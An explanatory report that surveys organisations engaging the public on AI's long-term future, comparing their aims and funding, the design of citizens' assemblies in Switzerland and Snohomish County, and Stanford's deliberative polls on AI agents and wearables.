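# Organisations that engage the public on the long-term future of AI: what they do and how well it works

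## What public engagement on the long-term future of AI means, and who does it

Public engagement on the long-term future of AI means helping people without technical training think about where the technology is heading, and giving them some say in it. Charities, university centres, consultancies and campaign groups do this work. Some bring randomly chosen citizens together to discuss an issue. Others collect opinions for AI companies or run courses, and others pay for videos and lobby parliaments.

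In this report, advanced AI means AI systems that match or exceed human experts across most kinds of intellectual work, and the systems leading towards them. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at virtually all intellectual tasks. Campaigners sometimes define it by power rather than ability. ControlAI, a group that wants a worldwide ban, describes it on its home page, *Superintelligent AI*, as AI "more powerful than any individual, any company, or any nation". The difference matters in polls and petitions that use the word, because a person may accept a very capable machine but reject a very powerful one. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects, so the term also covers futures in which people survive but permanently lose control of their affairs.

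The most basic question for the public is whether anyone should build superintelligence at all, which ControlAI opposes. Another is how fast to develop AI. The protest group PauseAI US wants nobody to build powerful AI before knowing how to keep it safe, according to the grant summary in the Future of Life Institute's *PauseAI US* (2026). A third question is who should control AI. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Global Dialogues*, a programme that gathers opinions from around the world, objects that a small share of the people affected decide when to release a model and what principles it should follow. A fourth is what work and society would look like afterwards. The preamble to the Future of Life Institute's *Keep The Future Human* (2026) describes a "race to replace" people, at first as carers and companions and later in most jobs and positions of authority. As is common in this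 field, that wording already contains an answer to the question.

Much of the engagement with "AI" in its title concerns none of these questions. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes an October 2025 exercise on a Colorado consumer law that covers algorithms that make decisions about people, but not generative AI. That same autumn, Connected by Data, a British non-profit, had more than 1,000 students discuss the use of generative AI in education. Organisers may choose such topics because they are easier to deliberate on. Connected by Data's *Annual Report 2025–26* includes the lesson that deliberation works best on an issue or tool the participants have a stake in, and less well on abstract matters. This lesson comes from practitioners' experience, not a measured comparison. If it is right, the long-term future is a harder subject, and success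 with a topic like generative AI in education is weak evidence that deliberation on the long-term future would work.

### Deliberation, education and advocacy

An organiser may want to hear the public's considered judgement (deliberation), improve their understanding (education) or win their support for a position (advocacy). These are easy to confuse because all three can involve a meeting with experts and a final questionnaire.

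DemocracyNext, a research institute in The Hague, works on deliberation and promotes sortition, which means choosing participants by lottery, usually with adjustments so that the group resembles the population. Practitioners call such a group a mini-public if it then learns about an issue and deliberates on it. DemocracyNext's *Policy Plan* (2026) describes citizens' assemblies in which members hear a range of experts, weigh the options in small groups and send the responsible authority the proposals that win a supermajority. The organisers have to be indifferent to which proposal wins. If they pick speakers to favour one answer, the result is worthless as a public judgement, even if the answer is correct. The tests of success are therefore whether the group resembled the population, whether members heard a strong case on each side, and whether the authority responded.

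DemocracyNext campaigns for sortition and argues that company owners, experts and politicians cannot settle AI's place in society on their own. But it says it has no active project on AI governance. Its plan covers projects on cities, museums and workplaces, and a network on technology for deliberation, so at present it mostly offers the AI debate a method.

The clearest case of education is BlueDot Impact, which runs free online courses on AI safety and related subjects. One of them, *The Future of AI*, is a two-hour introduction that anyone can take alone and without a technical background. The longer courses combine weekly reading with live discussion among about eight people. An educator owes students accuracy and a fair account of what experts dispute, and the obvious test of a course is whether students know more afterwards or reason better. BlueDot's published results reflect a different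 goal, which its *About us* page gives as "to build the workforce that protects humanity". It reports that it has trained more than 10,000 people and lists the employers that alumni have joined. Someone who takes the two-hour course, understands it and goes back to nursing is a success for public education but adds little to that workforce.

ControlAI does advocacy, so it starts from a position it already holds. ControlAI's *About Us* lists draft bills for Britain and the United States, press coverage, videos and work to influence policymakers. The group measures its progress by the number of lawmakers it reaches and wins over. Over 125 in Britain and over 30 in Canada support its campaign, and it has briefed more than 400 across four countries. Advocates owe their audience honesty but don't have to give opponents equal time. ControlAI's American arm is a 501(c)(4), a tax category that suits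 advocacy because it permits lobbying as a main activity. A 501(c)(3) charity, such as the Collective Intelligence Project, may lobby only within limits.

If an evening event left people better informed and less worried about extinction, organisers with different aims would judge it differently. The convenor of a deliberation would treat the result simply as a finding, a teacher would want to know whether what people learned was true, and campaigners for a ban would have to call the event a failure.

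Several organisations pursue more than one aim. The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, offers prizes for educational material on superintelligence and grants to "educate and engage" the general public, while an essay by its executive director argues for blocking the development of superintelligence. The Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit in San Francisco, describes its work as research and advocacy. In June 2026 it appointed a head of public engagement to turn its research into narratives that "reach and move audiences beyond the technical community" (Center for AI Safety, 2026).

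The Seismic Foundation tries both to inform the public and to mobilise it. In the Women's Forum's profile *Sander Volten*, its founder describes the work as building understanding of AI, creating urgency and encouraging action. Seismic also co-wrote *From catastrophic to concrete*, which tested messages on 1,063 people and found that risks to jobs and children were the most effective at mobilising them and existential risk the least. A campaigner can reasonably respond by talking about jobs, but a teacher would be wrong to drop extinction from the syllabus because it tested badly.

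Connected by Data also mixes aims, but to a lesser degree. It runs deliberations and is the interim secretariat of the Citizens' Track on AI, a campaign to make citizen deliberation central to international AI governance. In that role it advocates for citizens to be heard, without promoting any particular conclusion. This advocacy still gives it a reason to report that deliberation works, and its student exercise was evaluated by one of its fellows and one of its associates.

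### The main organisations and their money

The organisations pursuing these aims have very different budgets. The Future of Life Institute spent $46.2 million in 2025, according to its *Finances*, including $5.8 million on media and outreach and $26.7 million on grants to other charities. DemocracyNext's entire operating income that year was €811,714, roughly a sixth of the institute's media and outreach spending. BlueDot has raised $71 million since it began. Good Ventures, a philanthropic foundation, lists a three-year grant of $25.6 million to BlueDot, recommended by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. This is a small sample, but it suggests that a convenor of citizens' assemblies such as DemocracyNext works on a much smaller scale than the larger educators and campaigners.

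How far to trust an organiser's neutrality also depends on who funds it. The Future of Life Institute refuses money from AI companies and governments. Its largest donor by far is the programmer Vitalik Buterin, who has no role in its decisions. The Collective Intelligence Project relies on philanthropic donations and takes no commercial contracts, though its partners include AI labs.

Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab works more closely with industry. Its *Industry-Wide Deliberative Forum Invites Public to Weigh In* names Cohere, Meta, Oracle and PayPal as participants in a public forum on AI agents (systems that carry out tasks for a user), with the Collective Intelligence Project as adviser. Microsoft and DoorDash joined later, as the lab announced in *DoorDash and Microsoft join Industry-Wide Deliberative Forum on Future of AI Agents*. The forum puts citizens' views in front of the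 people who build the products, who also have a commercial interest in which questions come up.

Some funding is harder to trace, and some passes between organisations in the field. ControlAI's entry in the Bundestag lobby register (2026), which German law requires of lobbyists, gives a Washington address and lists one donor for February to December 2025, Secure Future Research, which gave between €110,001 and €120,000. Longterm Wiki's *Center for AI Safety (CAIS)*, a database entry checked by an AI model, records that the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $289,000 for the center in 2025 and $772,000 for its sister Action Fund. The Future of Life Institute granted PauseAI US $200,000. The main PauseAI body is a separate Dutch foundation, set up in February 2024. PauseAI's *Legal Information* gives the foundation's goal as to "mitigate the most catastrophic risks of AI".

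Plans in this field can be much larger than the work done so far. Missions Publiques designs and runs citizen deliberations, and the World Economic Forum's *Missions Publiques* describes it as a social enterprise in Paris and Berlin. It launched a global coalition with Stanford in February 2025. Missions Publiques' *A Coalition for Inclusive AI* sets a target of more than 10,000 citizens from over 100 countries for the first round, and reports one trial so far, with 70 students. Connected by Data is winding down. Freeguard (2026), in *Data and AI public engagement*, expects it to close in March 2027, at the end of a campaign it always intended to last five years.

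The table lists the main organisations active in 2026. A dash in the last column means that the organisation's funding is not specified. The Seismic Foundation's location comes from *On the Razor's Edge* (2025), which announced the foundation's survey of more than 10,000 people in the United States and Europe.

| Organisation | Aim | Method | Country | Main funders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DemocracyNext | Deliberation | Designs and promotes citizens' assemblies | Netherlands | Quadrivium, Rockefeller and Evens foundations; National Endowment for Democracy |
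| Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab | Deliberation | Deliberative polls; forum with companies | United States | – |
| Collective Intelligence Project | Deliberation | Collects public input for AI developers | United States | Philanthropic donors only |
| Connected by Data | Deliberation and advocacy | Public panels, training, policy campaigns | United Kingdom | Ford Foundation, ISWE and the Department for Education, for particular projects |
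| Missions Publiques | Deliberation | National and global citizen dialogues | France and Germany | – (France, Switzerland and the UK support its AI coalition) |
| BlueDot Impact | Education and recruitment | Free courses, career grants | United States and United Kingdom | Open Philanthropy |
| Center for AI Safety | Research, education and advocacy | Research, policy advice, media work | United States | Survival and Flourishing Fund |
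| Future of Life Institute | Advocacy and education | Campaigns, contests, grants | United States | Vitalik Buterin |
| ControlAI | Advocacy | Briefings for lawmakers, videos, letter-writing | United Kingdom and United States | Secure Future Research |
| PauseAI | Advocacy | Protests, volunteer lobbying | Netherlands, with a US group | Future of Life Institute (US group) |
| Seismic Foundation | Advocacy and education | Opinion research, media campaigns | United States (New York) | – |

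### Participants, the wider public and decisions

Engagement can change what participants know and think and whether they feel able to take part in politics. It can also change the wider public, most of whom never took part, and decisions by governments or companies. People Powered's *Our 2025 Impact Report is here* (2026) announces a research brief that divides the effects of citizens' assemblies in nearly the same way, into effects on people, communities and governments. The brief draws on 66 studies from 24 countries.

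A strong result at one level implies little about the others. An assembly of 100 people may transform its members while the rest of the country never hears of it, and a campaign may win over a minister without changing public opinion. Uptake is a traceable effect of a public exercise on what a government or company decides. Connected by Data has a fair example, though on a present-day topic. An official at England's Department for Education credits the views of students who took part with directly informing the national safety standards for generative AI products in education. The official's statement is better evidence than the organiser's word alone, although the department partly funded the exercise.

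Views, signatures and attendance figures measure reach, which belongs to none of the three levels. An organisation must reach the wider public to affect it, but it can also buy reach. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that all the videos on ControlAI's own YouTube channel drew just over 8,000 views in 2025 and 2026, while a single paid collaboration with a YouTube creator drew 1.6 million. The difference reflects the creator's existing audience, and neither figure shows whether anyone believed the video, remembered it or acted on it. PauseAI's counts of over 1,000 members, more than 15 protests and over 30 media appearances have much the same limitation, since they record effort. The lawmakers who support ControlAI's campaign are a less clear case because lawmakers do make decisions, but signing a statement is still quite different from voting on a bill.

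To find out whether people changed, researchers most often use a pre-post design, asking the same people the same questions before and after an event. This design alone cannot separate the event's effect from the effects of whatever else happened in the meantime, so careful researchers add a control group of comparable people who did not take part. Suppose that support for an AI treaty rises from 40% to 55% among participants over a month in which AI is constantly in the news, and from 40% to 47% in the control group. The event then accounts for 8 points of the 15-point rise. The accuracy of this estimate depends on how well the groups match. People who spend a weekend discussing AI may already be more open to changing their minds than people who decline, and the surest remedy is to choose at random who attends and who waits.

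Sample size also affects how precise the results are. Stanford's October 2025 poll had control groups, with 202 participants from across the United States and 52 from Colorado. In a simple random sample of 52 people, a single percentage has a margin of error of about 14 points either way, compared with about 7 points in a sample of 202. Researchers can measure a change within the same group somewhat more precisely, because they compare each person's answers with that person's earlier ones.

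A control group does not remove the demand effect, which is the tendency of respondents to give the answer they think the researcher wants. Participants who have just spent two days with friendly organisers may feel this pressure strongly, while people in the control group, who never met the organisers, hardly feel it. The difference between the two groups' answers therefore includes the demand effect, which looks like persuasion or learning. Researchers can reduce it by having a separate survey firm ask the questions some weeks later without mentioning the event. They can also ask factual questions or observe what people do afterwards. The risk is greatest in tests of campaign messages, because the message itself usually makes clear which answer the sponsor wants.

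## How citizens' assemblies on AI work

Citizens' assemblies meet over several days. DemocracyNext's *Assembling an Assembly Guide* divides the work into design, deliberation, and follow-up after the members deliver their advice. *Deliberative Muscles & AI*, a DemocracyNext paper by Chwalisz, McKinney and colleagues (2026), reports that governments and other bodies have run more than 1,000 assemblies and similar forums. Assemblies on AI are still rare. The organiser of an American one in spring 2026 knew of no earlier example, although one had met in Switzerland six months before.

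The Swiss assembly brought 40 residents of the French-speaking cantons to EPFL, the federal institute of technology in Lausanne, for four days in November 2025. EPFL's AI Center organised it with the University of Geneva, and Demoscan, a Swiss association that specialises in selecting citizens by lottery, designed and ran the sessions. Civic Genius, a programme of the non-profit National Civic League, ran the American assembly in Snohomish County, near Seattle, over three weekends in May and June 2026. The think tank New America is sometimes named alongside the American assembly, but it only co-hosted an online discussion of the results in November 2026.

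Project Save the World, a forum linked to the Canadian *Peace Magazine*, held a much smaller "AI Risk Inquiry" in autumn 2025. It used parts of the citizens' assembly method but did not choose participants by lot. It is still a useful comparison because it spent far more of its time on the long-term future than the other two.

### Setting the question

Organisers first set the remit, which is the question the assembly has to answer. A narrow remit makes it more likely that the authority can use the advice, but it also settles some matters before members deliberate. The National Civic League's *Snohomish County Civic Assembly*, which announced the American assembly, gave the question as how the county should use AI to make services "more effective and efficient". That wording assumes the county should use AI, and some members arrived thinking it shouldn't. One of them, Hillary Moralez, had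 hoped to "just stop everything" but came to see this as "completely not an option", according to *Snohomish County looks to its residents for AI policy* (2026), a report by KNKX, a local public radio station. Other members may have persuaded her, but the question left little room for her view, as did the county's existing use of AI tools for resource planning, licence-plate cameras and support for emergency call operators.

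The Swiss organisers let members choose the issues. This took until the third day, so members had only the fourth to write and approve their proposals, and some are vague. In one, they ask society to "develop and adopt protective measures" for workers, without naming any. The Snohomish members, whose subject was fixed from the start, could be more precise. They asked, for example, that a county employee check by hand any algorithmic outcome that harms a resident, and offer a way to appeal. With only four to six days, organisers probably have to give up either some openness in the agenda or some precision in the advice.

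### Choosing members by lottery

Sortition usually has two stages. The organisers invite a large number of people at random, and then hold a lottery among those who accept. They adjust this lottery, called a stratified draw, so that the final group roughly matches the population in traits such as age, sex and education.

The EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026), the final report on the Swiss exercise, gives unusually full figures for each stage. The Federal Statistical Office supplied 7,000 random addresses, and each was sent a letter with a short questionnaire about AI and an invitation to volunteer. Of the 734 people who answered, 177 were interested and free on all four days, so only 2.5% of those invited entered the lottery.

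About 49% of these volunteers had a university-level education, compared with 44% of all respondents, and only 7% placed themselves at the right-hand end of the political scale, compared with 11%. The organisers corrected for these differences by giving volunteers different chances of selection. Graduates got 15 of the 40 seats. About 87 volunteers were graduates and 90 were not, so a graduate had roughly a 17% chance of a seat and a non-graduate 28%. When someone declined, the organisers drew a replacement in the same way.

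Weighting can only correct for the traits that organisers put into the draw. The Swiss targets covered age, sex, education and politics, with some attention to canton, but not attitudes to AI, although the questionnaire had asked about them. Non-graduates who give up two weekends to discuss AI may be very different from those who throw the letter away. The comparison with survey respondents also understates the problem, because nine in ten invitees never answered the survey. The organisers suspect that the technical subject put off people who felt they knew too little.

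Civic Genius tried harder to reach people who don't normally volunteer. It posted 15,000 letters and delivered about 250 more by hand to social services and care providers, hoping to include people without a permanent address. It then used software called Panel to draw a representative group of 40, according to the National Civic League's *Snohomish County Civic Assembly on AI*. Members received $500 for about 40 hours, plus free childcare.

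Only 32 of the 40 residents selected came on the first day, and 29 stayed to the end, according to Greene Barrett's *A New Way to Hear from the Public*. Losing 11 of 40 people can make even a carefully drawn group unrepresentative, especially if those who drop out have something in common, such as working weekend shifts. Publicity for the assembly has tended to use the original figure of 40. New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI*, the notice for the November discussion, describes 40 residents deliberating.

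Assemblies are expensive for the number of people they involve. Stipends for the 29 people who finished the Snohomish assembly come to $14,500. That is probably a small part of the total cost, since the organisers also had to pay for the mailing, experienced staff and six days of meetings with eight facilitators. Five foundations funded the Snohomish assembly. The EPFL AI Center and Stiftung Mercator Schweiz, a Swiss foundation, funded the Swiss assembly.

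The Inquiry was much cheaper and much less representative. Its announcement, Peace Magazine's *Preparing for AI's Dangers?* (2025), said participants had to be paying subscribers to Project Save the World's newsletter. Fifteen people registered and eight took part in the final session. The transcript, Peace Magazine's *Deliberating About Artificial Intelligence* (2026), says the organisers were "not able to use sortition" and calls the group diverse because it included Russians, Californians, an Australian, an Indian and a Canadian. But people who pay for this newsletter have probably worried about global catastrophe before, wherever they come from.

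### Briefing and witnesses

Members then spend a day or more learning about the subject from experts, whom they can question. An organiser can most easily bias the outcome at this stage, deliberately or not, because members new to the subject can't easily tell what the speakers have left out.

In Switzerland the main lecturer was Marcel Salathé, co-director of the EPFL AI Center, who spoke on the first two days. His introduction covered how AI works, what data and energy it needs, and Swiss initiatives in the field. The assembly also met two members of parliament, from the Centre and Green parties, and heard Olga Baranova of the association CH++. It later called for lasting public funding of AI research, giving as examples EPFL, which had convened the assembly, and Apertus, a Swiss language model that EPFL helped to build.

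This doesn't prove that anyone steered the members. In the survey, before any briefing, 57% of respondents already trusted universities to develop AI responsibly, compared with 10% for technology companies. In the exit questionnaire, members rated EPFL's neutrality 9.8 out of 11, which suggests that they didn't feel pushed, but they could hardly have noticed arguments that the speakers left out. The recommendation would have been more convincing if the host had had less at stake or the speakers had included a critic of public AI spending.

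The Snohomish members heard from University of Washington technologists, a law professor, a city councillor who works for Dell, and a former prime minister of Norway who happened to be in town. Another speaker, the chief executive of Civic Marketplace, praised the members' questions in Greene Barrett's article, but his company sponsored the article, so his praise should carry somewhat less weight. KNKX's reporter spoke about earlier coverage of city officials using ChatGPT. Nobody from the county government spoke, because the county executive kept staff away to protect the assembly's independence. Several members wanted to question the staff whose work they were writing rules for, and Councilmember Nate Nehring, a sponsor of the assembly, agreed with them.

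The Inquiry's materials were the most one-sided. Its announcement to prospective participants included the line "if you aren't worrying, you haven't been paying attention". Participants prepared for a session called "Rogue AI vs. Humanity" with a talk by Stuart Russell, a one-minute interview with Geoffrey Hinton and an article in which Eliezer Yudkowsky calls for shutting down advanced AI development. All three are well known for warning that AI could escape human control. Many researchers share their concern, but a fair briefing would also have included someone who doubts it.

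### Small groups and drafting

Most deliberation happens at small tables, where a facilitator tries to give everyone a turn. Confident speakers can take over a table, so organisers use exercises to prevent it. The Swiss members did a "power walk", meant to make them aware of unequal speaking time. In Snohomish, members wrote down their thoughts and shared them with one other person before speaking to a larger group.

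Facilitators can also be too controlling. Jessica Rhodes, a member of the Snohomish assembly, complained that the facilitators were "very dismissive" of concerns about the environmental effects of data centres. Jillian Youngblood, the director of Civic Genius, replied that they had to keep to the question the council wanted guidance on (Sanford, 2026, *Citizens work together to come up with their county's AI policies*). Rhodes and a few others wrote environmental recommendations in their own time, and after some argument the facilitators agreed to print them as an appendix. This was a decent compromise, since it kept the remit intact and still let the council see what the remit had excluded.

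The groups then draft proposals, criticise one another's and merge those that overlap. Snohomish members stuck notes on drafts around the room and disagreed, for example, over whether the county should drop an AI system at an error rate of 15% or nearer 5%. Different groups came up with similar ideas, which Youngblood took as a sign that those ideas would have broad appeal. The ideas may also have been similar because every group had heard the same speakers.

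Chwalisz and colleagues discuss when software should take over some of this work. They argue that an assembly produces more than a list of recommendations, because members also practise skills that democracy needs, such as reasoning about evidence, listening and tolerating conflict. They list seven of these skills, which they call "deliberative muscles". In their account, live translation strengthens these skills because it lets more people take part directly, while a chatbot that writes a member's contribution deprives that member of practice. The same tool may strengthen or weaken the skills, depending on how organisers use it. If a facilitator has a model summarise the discussion and presents the summary as "what you said", members may not recognise their own work in it. Giving members a rough first summary to revise together can save time and avoid this problem.

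The argument is plausible, but the paper presents it partly as a hypothesis and leaves measuring the effects of different designs to future work. The Swiss members deliberated without using AI and said so in their report.

### Counting support

Snohomish had the clearer voting rule. Members voted anonymously on their phones, and a recommendation needed 80% of the vote to pass. Members considered more than 50 proposals and passed 35. The final report listed proposals that got between 50% and 80% of the vote separately, as having "broad support", so the council could see them too.

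In a group this small, one person can decide the result. With 29 voters, a proposal needs 24 votes to reach 80%. One proposal was that the county "should utilize AI as a tool for employees" and not to replace an entire department or class of job. It got 79%, which is 23 of 29 votes if everyone voted, so it failed by one vote. If one of the 11 absent members had come and voted for it, the press might have reported that residents opposed replacing county workers with AI.

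A high threshold also favours proposals that are hard to disagree with. The only unanimous proposal in Snohomish was that the county should use AI only where it is the best solution, considering factors such as accuracy and accountability. People with opposite views on how widely to use AI can vote for that.

The Swiss assembly also voted, first on which issues mattered most and later to choose between competing proposals. The final report gives no threshold or tallies, so readers can't tell whether a proposal had 40 supporters or 21. The format largely determined the number of proposals, with two addressed to society and two to politicians on each of five issues. That makes 20, the number given on the report's title page and in its summary, but the English text lists only 19. Members endorsed the report as a whole, rating it 10.4 out of 11 on average, but some may still have disliked individual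 proposals.

Project Save the World's AI Risk Inquiry didn't vote. Its moderator, Metta Spencer, read out questions, watched for nods and announced the result. On whether AI seriously threatens humanity, two participants objected that the danger depended on design or control and was not inherent, and Spencer then declared a consensus. On basic income, the group openly disagreed. The published text, Peace Magazine's *Project Save the World's "AI Risk Inquiry" Final Recommendations* (2026), avoids the question by advising that the effects of unemployment be "vigorously addressed as they arise". Without a vote count, readers would need the transcript to learn that participants had disagreed.

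### How much of the long-term future reaches the agenda

The table sorts the recommendations by subject. "Present uses" includes problems people already face, such as deepfakes, copyright and the energy use of data centres. The last column covers keeping advanced AI under human control and preventing its catastrophic misuse. A few recommendations could fit in more than one column.

| Exercise | Present uses | Jobs and retraining | General governance and research | Advanced AI |
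|---|---|---|---|---|
| French-speaking Switzerland (19 listed) | 11 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Snohomish County (35) | All, because of the remit | – | – | 0 |
| AI Risk Inquiry (9) | 2 | 1 | 3 | 3 |

When Missions Publiques announced its global coalition of assemblies in February 2025, one AI safety advocate predicted that safety would not come up by default in most assemblies outside a few countries. The advocate expected most assemblies outside Britain and the United States to dilute the topic heavily. Politicians might then conclude that the public had considered AI and found little to fear from its long-term development.

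The Swiss assembly is the best test of this prediction, because its members chose their own issues. In the survey beforehand, 63% of respondents were very or extremely concerned that AI could become too powerful or uncontrollable, and 59% were as concerned about job losses. The EPFL AI Center's *AI, good servant, bad master* reports that about 40% put preventing uncontrolled or dangerous AI among their top two priorities for Swiss policy. Yet the assembly chose the world of work as one of its five issues and made four proposals about it, and made none about loss of control. Loss of control appears only in the report's preamble, where members call for limits on AI's "autonomous decision-making capacity" and for "a relationship of control rather than dependence". Even this may refer mainly to ordinary software that makes choices for people.

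The prediction that safety would not come up was too strong, but the expectation of dilution fits the Swiss result well. The survey had listed loss of control among possible problems, and people readily agree that a listed danger is worrying. The preamble is better evidence that the concern was the members' own, because the organisers compiled it from spontaneous remarks at the end. The concern did not carry through to the proposals. One likely reason is that members had a single day to draft concrete proposals for Swiss society and politicians. It is much harder to say what Switzerland should do about a superintelligence built in California or China than what a federal office should do about copyright.

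Snohomish is only weak evidence against the idea that American assemblies would be an exception, because a county assembly on county services had no reason to discuss superintelligence. Its reported recommendations cover disclosure, audits, data leaks, appeals and a permanent oversight board. *Civic Assembly develops AI guidelines for local government*, a summary by the German association Mehr Demokratie written with the help of AI, also lists pilot projects and staff training. The proposal on replacing whole departments came closest to the long-term future, but it fell one vote short.

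In its recommendations on advanced AI, the Inquiry supported international "red lines" and designs that keep AI under human control, and described a pause in development as ideal but unrealistic. Participants could not agree on whether developers should publish the weights of their models (the numbers that determine how a model behaves), because some feared that people would use open models to make dangerous viruses. The organisers had put loss of control on the programme and chosen the readings, so these results don't show what the public would raise unprompted.

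Organisers have sensible reasons for preferring near-term questions. Youngblood wanted to concentrate on what the county directly controls, and a council can act on advice about its own software. *Help the county write rules for AI's robots* (2026), an editorial in the local Herald newspaper, described a plan for the council to explain which proposals it would adopt and why. *Snohomish County Council recognizes civic assembly's work on AI* (Richmond, 2026) reported that the council has since recognised the assembly's work. Nehring also thought AI was less polarising than most subjects and that members would have fewer fixed opinions about it. That argument applies at least as well to the long-term future, because most people have had even less occasion to take sides on it.

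A more basic objection is that even experts don't know enough about advanced AI to deliberate on it usefully. Leon Kosals, a professor who took part in the Inquiry, argued that people cannot yet define or measure the risk. The reply is that experts can give their estimates and explain where they disagree, and citizens can then judge what risk is acceptable and who should be allowed to impose it. Another participant, the interpreter Alexey Prokhorenko, made such a judgement when he called even a 2% or 5% risk to humanity unacceptable. A physicist has no special authority over that judgement. Assemblies have also dealt with climate change, which requires similar decisions now about uncertain conditions decades away.

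Chwalisz and colleagues treat imagination as a skill members can practise, and define it as picturing possible futures "concretely enough to deliberate about them". They advise against asking a chatbot what the future will look like, because its answer may narrow the possibilities while seeming to broaden them. In a simpler exercise called civic theatre, members of the Snohomish County assembly acted out an emergency call in which an AI operator failed to grasp that someone was having a heart attack. People still answer the county's emergency calls, but members could argue about an AI operator once they had seen one fail. Facilitators could stage a similar scene about a government deciding whether to let a company train a superintelligence, which would partly answer the concern that the subject is too abstract for a room of strangers. They would still have to decide how the scene ends, and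 a disastrous ending would influence members just as a one-sided reading list would.

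## Deliberative polls on AI and how they measure changes of mind

A deliberative poll surveys participants before and after they deliberate, and its main result is the difference between their answers. Participants don't have to agree or write anything together, whereas a citizens' assembly ends with proposals that its members have voted on. James Fishkin, the political scientist who devised the method, wanted to know what the public would think about an issue if people had the time and information to consider it properly. He directs Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, which has run a series of these polls on AI, several of them with technology companies.

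### From the first survey to the second

The lab recruits a representative sample and asks its members to score a list of proposals, usually from 0 to 10. Participants then get a briefing that outside advisers have checked for balance, with arguments for and against each proposal. They discuss the proposals in small groups and choose questions for a panel of experts who disagree with one another. Afterwards they take the survey again. A control group fills in both surveys but takes no part in the event.

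The lab used to bring 200 to 300 people together for several days, with a trained moderator in each group. Its recent AI polls have run on an online platform that moderates the discussions itself. Gelauff, Goel and Sakshuwong, who helped to build the platform, describe it in *Technology-Supported Moderation in Online Deliberation* (2026). Each video room holds 8 to 15 people. The software mutes everyone until they ask to speak, gives each speaker 45 seconds and queues the others. Anyone who stays silent for about three minutes gets a private prompt, sometimes with the argument from the briefing that the group has discussed least. The group moves to the next proposal when a majority of those voting want to. In the last 15 minutes, participants write questions for the experts, rank and edit them, and choose two.

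The software flags abusive language to human supervisors but never corrects false statements. Stanford's guidelines also tell human moderators not to correct them, presumably to keep the moderators neutral. On a subject as technical as AI, participants therefore rely heavily on the briefing and the experts for accurate information. If someone says that a chatbot looks up its answers in a database, the rest of the group may not know that this is false.

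Replacing the human moderator doesn't seem to change the results much. Gelauff and colleagues cite a Finnish trial that randomly assigned people to meet in person, to talk by ordinary video with a human moderator, or to use the Stanford platform without one. Opinions shifted by similar amounts in all three groups. An audio-only trial in Nepal had mostly similar results. The trials covered drug policy, motoring taxes and farming, which people probably understand better than AI, so uncorrected mistakes may matter less there.

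Online polls can also be very short. For a November 2025 poll on AI agents, the lab scheduled two and a half hours of small-group discussion. The platform's totals imply that people who entered a room averaged about an hour and 40 minutes there, plus any time with the experts. Members of the Snohomish County assembly had about 40 hours. A deliberative poll therefore measures what people think after a good introduction to a subject rather than after long study.

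### Subtracting the control group

To isolate the event's effect, researchers subtract the control group's change from the participants' change:

effect = (participants after − participants before) − (controls after − controls before)

Suppose, with invented figures, that participants and controls both score the proposal "Governments should approve powerful AI models before release". The participants' average rises from 5.0 to 6.4 and the controls' from 5.6 to 5.9. The effect is (6.4 − 5.0) − (5.9 − 5.6), or 1.1 points. Comparing only the final scores would give 0.5, which understates the effect because the participants started lower.

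A poor match between the two groups would still distort the result. Organisers of a 2022 Norwegian poll addressed this by comparing two groups that both deliberated, but on different topics, so neither group consisted of people who had stayed at home. One topic was the use of AI in public decisions about refugee placement, helping people on welfare into work, and parole. Participants became more supportive of using AI once they knew more about these cases, according to CDDRL, the Stanford centre that houses the lab.

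An average can also hide large changes in individual opinions. If half the participants raise their scores by three points and the other half lower theirs by three, the average change is zero, although everyone has changed their mind.

### The forum on AI agents

Meta, the owner of Facebook, has sponsored these polls since 2022, under the name Community Forums. The first, on bullying and harassment in virtual worlds, involved more than 6,300 people in 32 countries. In 2023, 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States considered how chatbots should behave, including whether users should be able to have romantic relationships with them. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (2025) covers the 2024 forum, in which nearly 900 people in India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey discussed AI agents.

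The Industry-Wide Forum of November 2025 again covered agents, this time with five other companies alongside Meta. Its 503 participants, from the United States and India, favoured agents for repetitive or low-risk tasks and were wary of them in medicine and finance, but became more open to such uses if the agent had to get approval before completing an action. They wanted to know when they were dealing with an agent. They also preferred agents that adapt to the user's culture, as long as the agent asks about it rather than guessing from location or language.

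These preferences are sensible, but it is hard to tell how far deliberation produced them, because Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* and Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* (2026) both summarise the results in words, without the scores from before and after deliberation. Before hearing any briefing, most people might already have wanted to approve an agent's bank transfers.

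Joelle Pineau, Cohere's chief AI officer, said the results underscored the importance of the company's existing focus on security, privacy and safeguards. Rob Sherman of Meta said the forum showed how companies and researchers can collaborate. Neither named a product or policy that would change. After the 2024 forum, Meta promised to publish more about how it acts on results, according to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta and Stanford’s Deliberative Democracy Lab Release Results from Second Community Forum*. Meta's page on the 2025 forum is disappointing by that standard, because it lists the findings and recommends more consultation but reports no decision that followed. The lab has announced a 2026 forum with more companies.

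### Shifts in numbers

Another Meta forum in November 2025 dealt with AI wearables, especially glasses that can record and interpret what the wearer sees. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2026) reports the answers of 319 American participants, with detailed figures that are missing from the summaries of the agents forum. The table shows some of the largest shifts, and one small shift for comparison.

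| Proposal | Support before → after | No opinion before → after | Change in average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workplaces and schools should decide how people use AI glasses there | 62.7% → 80.4% | 6.7% → 1.7% | +1.30 |
| There should be no rules at work or school | 26.8% → 17.4% | 9.1% → 2.6% | −1.13 |
| There should be no rules in public | 35.8% → 24.3% | 8.3% → 0.4% | −1.04 |
| People should decide for themselves in private | 70.3% → 83.5% | 8.1% → 0.9% | +0.83 |
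| Glasses should always process the surroundings and decide when to record | 18.2% → 16.0% | 13.3% → 3.9% | −0.76 |
| Governments should decide how people use AI glasses in public | 31.6% → 38.9% | 10.6% → 3.2% | +0.20 |

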